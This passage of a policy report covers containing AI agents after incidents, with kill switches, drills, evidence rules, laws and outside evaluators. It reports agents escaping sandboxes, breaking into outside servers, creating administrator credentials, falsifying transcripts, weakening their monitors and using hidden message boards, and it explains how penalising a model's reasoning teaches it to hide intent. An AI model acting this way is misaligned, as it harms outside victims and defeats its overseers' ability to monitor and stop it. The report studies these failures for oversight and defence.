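Control Room cuts off the model, but the job's other software may keep running. Suppose the export-button agent has started a program that copies files to another server every minute. Without the model, nobody plans the next step, but the program goes on copying. A complete stop needs several measures:

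| Measure | What it ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse further model output | New plans and new requests | Programs already running, valid logins |
| Stop the machine | Programs on that machine | Subagents and programs elsewhere |
| Cut the network connection | Contact with other systems from that machine | Damage inside it, and anything already sent out |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with those credentials | Sessions that are already open, and accounts the agent created |
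| Rebuild the environment | Hidden changes to files and software | Changes on shared services and at other organisations |

Material left behind by one agent can also help later ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, a model from the same family as Astra found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to create a new administrator credential. The model was in a separate test run, so stopping the earlier agents had not removed the danger they had created.

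Several security companies now sell kill switches to businesses that use agents. CrowdStrike announced one that stops an agent, prevents it from restarting on chosen machines and removes its access to the corporate network. It currently stops the agent at a gateway, and a version that acts on the agent's own machine is planned. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and the system logs each use. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists rival products from Straiker, which can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools and data, and Trust3 AI, which can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

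These descriptions come mostly from the sellers. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes, of the security company Mitiga, objects that stopping an agent is easy but knowing in time which one to stop is hard. Mitiga has an interest in that view, but the 2026 incidents largely support it. So does a survey by WanAware, another vendor, cited by IT Brew. Nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. The September run is the main exception, since OpenAI knew which run to stop and still took two and a half hours to stop it.

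### Stand-down drills

A drill can reveal such a fault before an incident occurs. Homeland Security Newswire describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer access systems. It recommends withholding system access until agents pass the drill, and testing them while they work as a team.

For the export-button job, the company could start a coordinating agent and three helpers in a sealed copy of its network, then plant a harmless breach halfway through the work, such as a login with a canary credential. Staff would record the times of the alert, its acknowledgement, the order to stop and the last action by any agent. Afterwards they would check whether the agents' credentials still work, whether any programs are still running, and whether a helper or a newly started agent has picked up the unfinished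 work. A drill with a single agent could not reveal a problem like the one at OpenAI, where one agent took over another's notes and went on to direct much of the group.

The on-call staff should not know the date of the drill. If they do, it tests the software but not their decision-making, which took up most of the time in September. Whether the agents recognise a drill matters less, as long as stopping them does not depend on their cooperation.

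In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they recommended regular exercises. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Exercises cannot remove that risk, but they let an operator measure how quickly it responds and compare that with how quickly its agents could do damage.

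### Keeping the evidence

In the US agencies' guidance, Key Practice 5 (evidence) can conflict with Key Practice 6 (shutting activity down). Destroying a single-use machine ends the activity on it but also destroys the record of what happened. An operator can avoid this by disconnecting the machine and saving a copy of it before deleting it.

According to National Law Review, operators should keep, to the extent that an investigation needs them, the model's weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), the environments, the sandbox and network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. Operators also need tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let someone reconstruct each trajectory.

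Rejected actions show what an agent was looking for, but they are easy to discard because nothing came of them. The connection that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July was a warning, since the same agent then got out another way.

Under Practice 6, operators should shut down the affected trajectories automatically and pause similar agents. They need to define "similar" before an incident. The term could cover agents that run on the same model version, share a service with the affected agent or have exchanged messages with it. Operators should also revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove hidden communication channels. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it accidentally erased a message board. This practice would have required OpenAI to look for the board and keep a copy.

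Keeping so many records can conflict with a company's privacy duties and deletion schedules, and the law firm's summary advises companies to resolve these conflicts before an incident happens.

### Proving containment before a restart

Under Key Practice 7, operators should verify containment before agents resume. They should rebuild from known clean versions, patch or report the flaws the agents used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying its trajectory, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

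In a replay, an operator can feed the recorded actions to the new monitor to see whether it raises an alert, or put the agent back at the same point in a sealed copy of the environment to see whether the new boundary holds. OpenAI ran a check of this general kind on the model it had trained for long tasks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said that the new controls caught far more of the model's unwanted actions in its own tests, and that by its own rating the missed ones were low in severity.

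A repair must at least withstand a replay of the original attack, but the operator also has to attack the new boundary by other routes. Agents got past OpenAI's rebuilt store through new flaws within two days, even though a replay of the June break-in would have indicated that the repair worked. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same kind of access, and brought forward tests for other indirect routes out. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider.

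### Recovery that does not teach agents to hide

After an incident during training, the model also learns from how the developer responds. The obvious response, penalising the model for transcripts in which it planned something forbidden, can teach it to hide its intent while most of the misbehaviour continues. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this result from penalising a model's "bad thoughts".

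This happens because the penalty applies only to cheating that the model writes down. Suppose a model cheats on a task in 100 runs and writes down its plan in 90 of them. If training penalises those 90, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by not writing down the plan. The other 10 runs still earn their reward, so training pushes the model towards cheating without writing down its plan. The monitor then raises fewer alerts, which looks from the outside like a drop in cheating.

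Practice 7 therefore calls for "training-safe recovery", which has to avoid this effect without reinforcing the behaviour behind the incident. Developers can repair the environment so that the behaviour no longer earns a reward, and leave the affected runs out of the training data. They can also base penalties on what outside records show an agent did, rather than on its reasoning. The 2025 study recommends against strong pressure directly on a model's chain of thought. Penalising actions also carries some risk, because a model could learn to act where no record exists, so outside records need good coverage during training too.

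If a model has already learned the behaviour, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before it began, but this requires knowing when that was. OpenAI's research model trained for weeks while agents were using the message board, so a checkpoint from the day before the July attack would have contained some of what it had learned. Mediafax reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model in the September incident and to start a new run with additional alignment measures and tests.

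## What do laws and voluntary agreements require?

OpenAI paused its training runs and built Control Room on its own initiative. No US federal law required either step, and none sets a containment standard for AI agents. As of December 2026, the most detailed documents on containment are voluntary. Binding rules mainly require large developers to publish plans and report serious incidents.

| Instrument | Force and status | Whom it covers | Does it reach training and internal use? |
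|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary, October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Yes, this is their main subject |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Training and deployment |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes, through plans and risk summaries |
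| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same large developers | Much as in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | Yes for models bound for the market; doubtful for purely internal ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee in late November 2026 | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | No |

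| Instrument | Containment | Monitoring | Incident reports | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Detailed advice | Detailed advice | To victims, government and the public | None |
| White House Accord | A general promise that models will not hack | Internal controls with an outside assessment | To the company's own board | None |
| SB 53 | The developer's own plan | The developer's own plan | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
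| RAISE Act | The developer's own plan | The developer's own plan | 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act and code | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the code mentions sandboxes | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None, but subverting a monitor can trigger an order | 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security |

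### Unreleased models

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a law that covers only products on sale would not have applied to most of them.

The White House Accord covers training. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will have controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator will assess them, and a board committee will receive the findings.

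Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and decide what counts as a pass. Trump told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a regulator might still act against a company that ignored its promise, but it would have to show that the company lacked controls that the promise describes only vaguely.

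California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

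However, the developer writes the framework, so the law enforces whatever standard the developer chose. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could manage that risk well and still let its agents break into a medium-sized company.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same model with a shorter reporting deadline. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, lists Illinois among the states that have passed AI oversight laws. Illinois's frontier AI measure is SB 315. Two other California measures concern those who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies to certify models and some protection in lawsuits for the developers of certified models. The 2025 text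 of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither text set technical requirements for a sandbox.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The code of practice gives them a recognised way to show compliance. The code includes loss of control among the risks to assess, and its safeguards for model weights cover theft or sabotage by the model itself. This comes closer to containment than anything in the US state laws, but the code mainly protects the weights, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without copying any weights.

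The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission reads the duties as starting with the main training run, so they probably apply early in the development of a model intended for sale. It is much less clear whether they apply to a prototype that its developer never means to sell, which is how OpenAI described its research model.

### Key Practices 8 to 10

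The three reporting practices in the US agencies' guidance differ by audience. National Law Review summarises them:

- Practice 8, affected parties: the operator notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were only a stepping stone to another target. It gives their responders timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with the other companies involved, such as evaluators and infrastructure providers.
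- Practice 9, government: the operator meets its legal reporting duties first. It then voluntarily tells NIST's AI centre and the NSA's about control incidents and near-misses, with a focus on what the agents did without permission and why.
- Practice 10, the public: the operator publishes details where appropriate, and The Vanguard USA adds that it should do so "as early as feasible".

Near-misses are the most useful addition because no cybersecurity law requires a company to report an attempt that its sandbox stopped. The agent that failed to escape OpenAI's package store on 8 May harmed nobody, but an early report could have warned other developers using similar stores.

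The binding laws set a much higher threshold. Under SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack didn't kill or injure anyone. But some of the agents falsified their transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the attack qualifies under the exception. This was the year's largest incident, and the duty to report it should not depend on how a court interprets one clause.

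Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

Deadlines of this kind normally start when the company learns of an incident, so they don't address late detection. OpenAI discovered its break-in at the Australian health portal after 54 days, and it notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar. If both figures are right, a 72-hour rule would have eliminated most of the roughly 30 days between discovery and notice, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

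Other reporting bills are before Congress. According to the article on Lieu's website, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

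### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, reduce its computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut it down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order and the company would carry it out, so the government would not have a switch of its own.

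Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to find that a "covered incident" had taken place. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, as well as unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with a limit on one capability. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

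*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill may not cover it. That gap may be unintended, and a court could decide that a test stops being structured once the agents reach somebody else's server. A clearer text would keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and drop it as soon as an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

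Even with that change, an order in July would have come too late, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI knew they were its own. The bill fits OpenAI's October cases better, at least where the company also sells the model, because agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened their monitors. The power to issue an order would matter most in a long incident that a company could stop but chose not to.

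On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How voluntary guidance can acquire force

The agencies say that their practices are not legal or compliance guidance. But National Law Review, writing for companies' lawyers, expects these practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably.

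This could happen through a negligence claim. Suppose an agent with an open internet connection deletes another company's files, and the company sues. The company would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. It could point out that three federal agencies had published advice on strict allowlists before the accident and that the developer had none. The developer could answer that the practices are voluntary and that its own substitute was as good. The court would decide, treating the guidance as evidence but not as conclusive proof.

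The developer also could not rely on its competitors' lack of an allowlist as a defense. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

Lawsuits enforce standards slowly and unevenly. US courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a victim that spent a month replacing passwords might recover little. Contracts may work faster, because a customer or insurer can insist on a practice before anything goes wrong. National Law Review predicts that the agencies' definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires.

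The law firm also advises companies to have their lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. This conflicts with Practice 8, because a developer that follows the advice closely will hesitate to send a victim its transcripts. The practices do not address this conflict, but a law could resolve it by letting developers share a transcript with a victim's responders without giving up confidentiality for the rest of the investigation.

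NIST set out its next steps in Internal Report 8621, the road map that followed its May workshop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) links the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for including AI incidents in existing response doctrine. NIST plans to revise its incident and logging guides and to set up two groups: a community of interest on incident management, and Task Group 8, which will cover agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk describes Task Group 8 as still to come, but ExecutiveGov reports that its members had commented on the October practices, so it was evidently active in some form by then.

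Task Group 8 is the most likely place for a US containment standard to begin, because it brings together organisations that develop and test agents on long tasks. But the road map sets no deadlines. The group's remit is to discuss challenges and strategies, and it doesn't mention writing requirements that an inspector could check.

### Organisations that never ran an agent

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive estimates that about half of the year's incidents reached an outside party. None of the outside parties he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the guidance is not mainly addressed to them. Practice 8 helps them indirectly by telling developers to notify them, but the practices don't tell victims what to do or give them a way to insist on a notice that fails to arrive.

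Late notice does practical harm. Under the practices, a developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but only the victim can revoke the rest. Until someone notifies the victim, a password that an agent found and posted on a message board may still work.

India's experience suggests that organisations seldom notice by themselves when an AI model enters their systems. According to *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* in The New Indian Express, the country's cyber response agency, CERT-In, reported that several AI developers had told it of models reaching the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation and reading business records, some of them confidential. In every case the news came from the developer. Since 2022, India has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, but this requirement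 doesn't apply to incidents they fail to notice.

CERT-In now wants developers to isolate evaluations at the network level, use invented targets and credentials, stop a run automatically when an agent touches a third party's system, and notify victims. Its list is shorter than the US practices and is written from the victim's point of view. The automatic stop is particularly useful because nobody has to judge the agent's purpose.

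Existing law gives victims some remedies. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate claim. In the AISI case, GitHub, the code-sharing service, reportedly confirmed a violation and suspended the account an agent had created. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and state trespass laws may also apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The article on Lieu's website argues that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But the federal offences generally require knowledge or intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

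The Mitiga executive advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with every agent vendor. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger terms of this kind, according to ExecutiveGov. Such terms protect customers, but they can't help the operator of a health portal that an agent comes across during a training run. The operator has no contract with the developer, so only the law could require the developer to notify the operator.

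### Proposals for binding rules

In August 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published proposals for a federal response. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds* summarises them as enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements. The mandatory reports would close the gap in the Kill Switch bill.

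Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues in LawAI (2026) that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He calls for mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate serious cases, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government response capability in place before the next major incident.

The power to investigate would let a regulator examine how a developer handled an incident. Wijk and colleagues' remit excluded OpenAI's own detection and response, but an investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the run continue on 27 June. Visibility into internal use would help regulators find incidents that nobody has recognised yet, since they can't require a report on an event that the developer has filed as a failed attempt.

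A reporting duty also needs protection for those who comply. The panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* discussed safe harbours from liability and ways to prevent abuse of a reporting system. Aviation offers a model for reporting near-misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for AI developers could cover near-misses but exclude harm to outsiders, who would otherwise lose their remedy.

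Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common format for incident reports that countries could exchange, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects. At Irregular, one contractor's mistake affected developers and victims that may have been in several countries, and a national register would have recorded only part of the incident.

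### The case against binding rules now

Opponents can argue that nobody yet knows how to contain capable agents reliably. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information, says the field "lacks mature frameworks" for agents' security. Somani and colleagues also found that containing a loss of control would require technical advances. If a law demanded perfect containment, no inspector could confirm that developers had achieved it, and developers might respond by producing paperwork instead of improving containment.

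This is a good argument against writing a detailed containment code into statute. It is weaker against duties to test for an open connection before each run, keep logs where agents cannot reach them, and tell victims promptly, because these require no new science. *Agent Security RFI* itself warns that without frameworks, organisations will either hold back too much or push ahead until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

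A related worry is that a fixed checklist would go out of date, because agents find new ways around controls faster than legislators amend laws. A law, like a standard, could address this by requiring an outcome and a short list of minimum controls. The law could leave the details to a standard that experts revise, but it should set a deadline for finishing that standard, because NIST's road map does not.

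SB 53's main duties and the Kill Switch bill both start at $500 million in revenue, which spares nearly every start-up. But such thresholds may well also exempt Irregular, the specialist contractor that ran the environments where Anthropic's and Google's incidents happened. A containment duty should therefore stay with the developer when it hands a model to a contractor for testing. The developer could meet that duty by checking the contractor's network, and a small contractor would not need a compliance department.

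The objection about competition with China is harder to answer. Monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing at OpenAI, its pauses delayed research for weeks, and a US law would not bind Chinese developers. But OpenAI accepted the extra computing and delays after its agents had escaped, without any law requiring it to. A rule that prevented the escape could have saved time overall, although nobody has measured this. The objection is strongest against a rule that makes developers wait for official approval before each run, and very weak against a duty to notify a victim.

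Chinese companies also have reasons to want containment. The New Indian Express reports that researchers traced more than 2,600 attempts to scrape Alibaba's mapping service back to a group of agents running on Tencent's cloud, reportedly as part of an evaluation team's tests. The case makes an agreement on notifying victims easier to imagine than one on slowing development, though a single case doesn't show that China would match American rules.

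Developers also object to having to follow a different law in each state. Congress could respond by weakening existing duties as well as adding new ones. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create national rules on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws where they protect people better. No bill text had followed by 26 November.

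## Who should run the monitors and check them?

A monitor that agents cannot reach may still belong to the company whose conduct it records. When OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, the company held all records of the alert and the decision. It also set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded that decision.

The organisation that runs a monitor need not be the one that checks it, because the work is different. The operator has to receive alerts day and night and stop a job within minutes. The checker has to find out, usually over weeks, whether the monitor covers what the company claims and whether staff act on its alerts.

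### Five possible operators

| Operator | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Secrecy | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team in the developer | Low | Full | High | Minutes | Nothing leaves the company | Yes, if leaders delegate it |
| Hired test firm | Low to moderate, since the client pays | Whatever the contract allows | High in security | Minutes if it watches live, otherwise weeks | Protected by contract | Only by contract |
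| Cloud or data-centre owner | Moderate | Machines and traffic, but little of the agents' reasoning | High on infrastructure, lower on agents | Minutes | Already holds customers' systems | Can cut power or connections, within its contract |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Moderate to high | From narrow to nearly that of an employee | High on agents' behaviour, but few staff | Weeks to months | Staff may later work with a rival | None |
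| Government institute | High towards the company, lower towards the government | By consent, unless a law compels it | Varies by country | Usually weeks | Can handle state secrets | Only if a law grants it |

The developer's own team has the best claim to run the monitor because it knows the systems, can read everything and can send a stop order directly. Most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is still in the companies that build it (Fortune, 2026). But the team's managers may also want the run to finish. "Separate" should therefore mean that the team reports to someone outside research and can stop a run without asking permission. Anyone who overrules the team should have to sign a record saying so.

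A hired firm can monitor agents around the clock and has experience with other clients' break-ins. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can add expertise and methods independent of the developer's. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the July attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But the client chooses the firm and can replace it. A specialist firm can also make basic mistakes, as the open connections at Irregular showed.

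The owner of the data centre can record connections without relying on the developer's software, and can cut the power if the developer's stop mechanism fails. That would make it a good second line of defence, but it cannot easily tell what an agent is doing because it sees mostly encrypted traffic and processor activity. Data centre owners also vary in how independent they are of the developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google runs its own models in its own data centres.

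Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company temporarily. They can read agents' raw reasoning, ask staff why nobody acted on an alert, and tell the public what they find. No other operator in the table is independent of the company's management and can do all of this. But evaluators are too slow and too few to handle alerts, and they can only advise stopping a run.

A government institute doesn't rely on developers for revenue, can compare incidents across companies, and could be given legal powers that no private evaluator has. The UK's AISI still depends largely on companies' cooperation. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that AISI received an early snapshot of a model to test. An institute also needs oversight, since AISI's own agents went outside their permitted bounds in July.

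The most workable arrangement divides the work among several parties. A separate team at the developer runs the monitor, the data-centre owner keeps its own traffic records and an emergency cut-off, and outsiders check both. A government body would have the power to demand records and order a stop when the company refuses. A developer that wanted to hide a breach would have to falsify records it does not control. This arrangement costs more than using a single operator and requires clear rules about who acts first.

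### What outsiders could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders checking a developer's account. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators can learn how agents attacked from a sample chosen that way, but they can't reliably estimate how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone.

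The investigators noted these gaps in their early reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them the much larger set, which it had selected by searching for traces of the board. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. The public would have had a much weaker report under the original terms, which let the investigators ask for more data but left OpenAI to decide whether to provide it.

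METR has also listed what a thorough investigation of this kind needs, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's team at OpenAI had only some of the items.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
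| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most with some actions missing, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

With this access, outsiders could reconstruct what the agents did, correct the company's first explanation of why they did it and check how complete the data were. They could not find out whether training had caused the behaviour or whether the model would repeat it.

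The investigators also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board in some important way, though they thought it unlikely. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. Outsiders who arrive two weeks after an incident have to rely on whoever preserved the evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30. It also removed details of how the research model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and state on the first page whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. Such a statement lets readers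 judge how much a redaction matters, but they still have to trust the investigators.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. The credits pay nobody's salary, so they are a small conflict of interest. METR's wish to be invited back is a larger one. The investigators wrote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this awareness affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

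Few auditors would admit this, and METR does still criticise the companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and said the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Even so, an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. That board's investigators don't need the airline's invitation, so writing a critical report doesn't keep them off the next case.

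### The pledges of September and what followed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

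Negotiations over publication were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

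Anthropic announced its terms for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

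OpenAI followed on 16 November with its four pilots, which are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their controls in training, tests and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed in principle on a further test of the company's monitors, but not on its scope.
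- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because such a model drove the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will read them.

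The assessors' contact with employees is also disputed. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

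A company has good reason to stop informal remarks from becoming published findings, but an employee is unlikely to report that managers ignored an alert if the company learns of the conversation first. This concern is greater because OpenAI dismissed three employees this autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

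In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle ask why staff there let a suspicious run continue, which is outside the published scope of every assessor at OpenAI.

### Who pays, and who is left to hire?

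Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them, while an accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit.

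Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a separate problem. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its first named evaluator, however, was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

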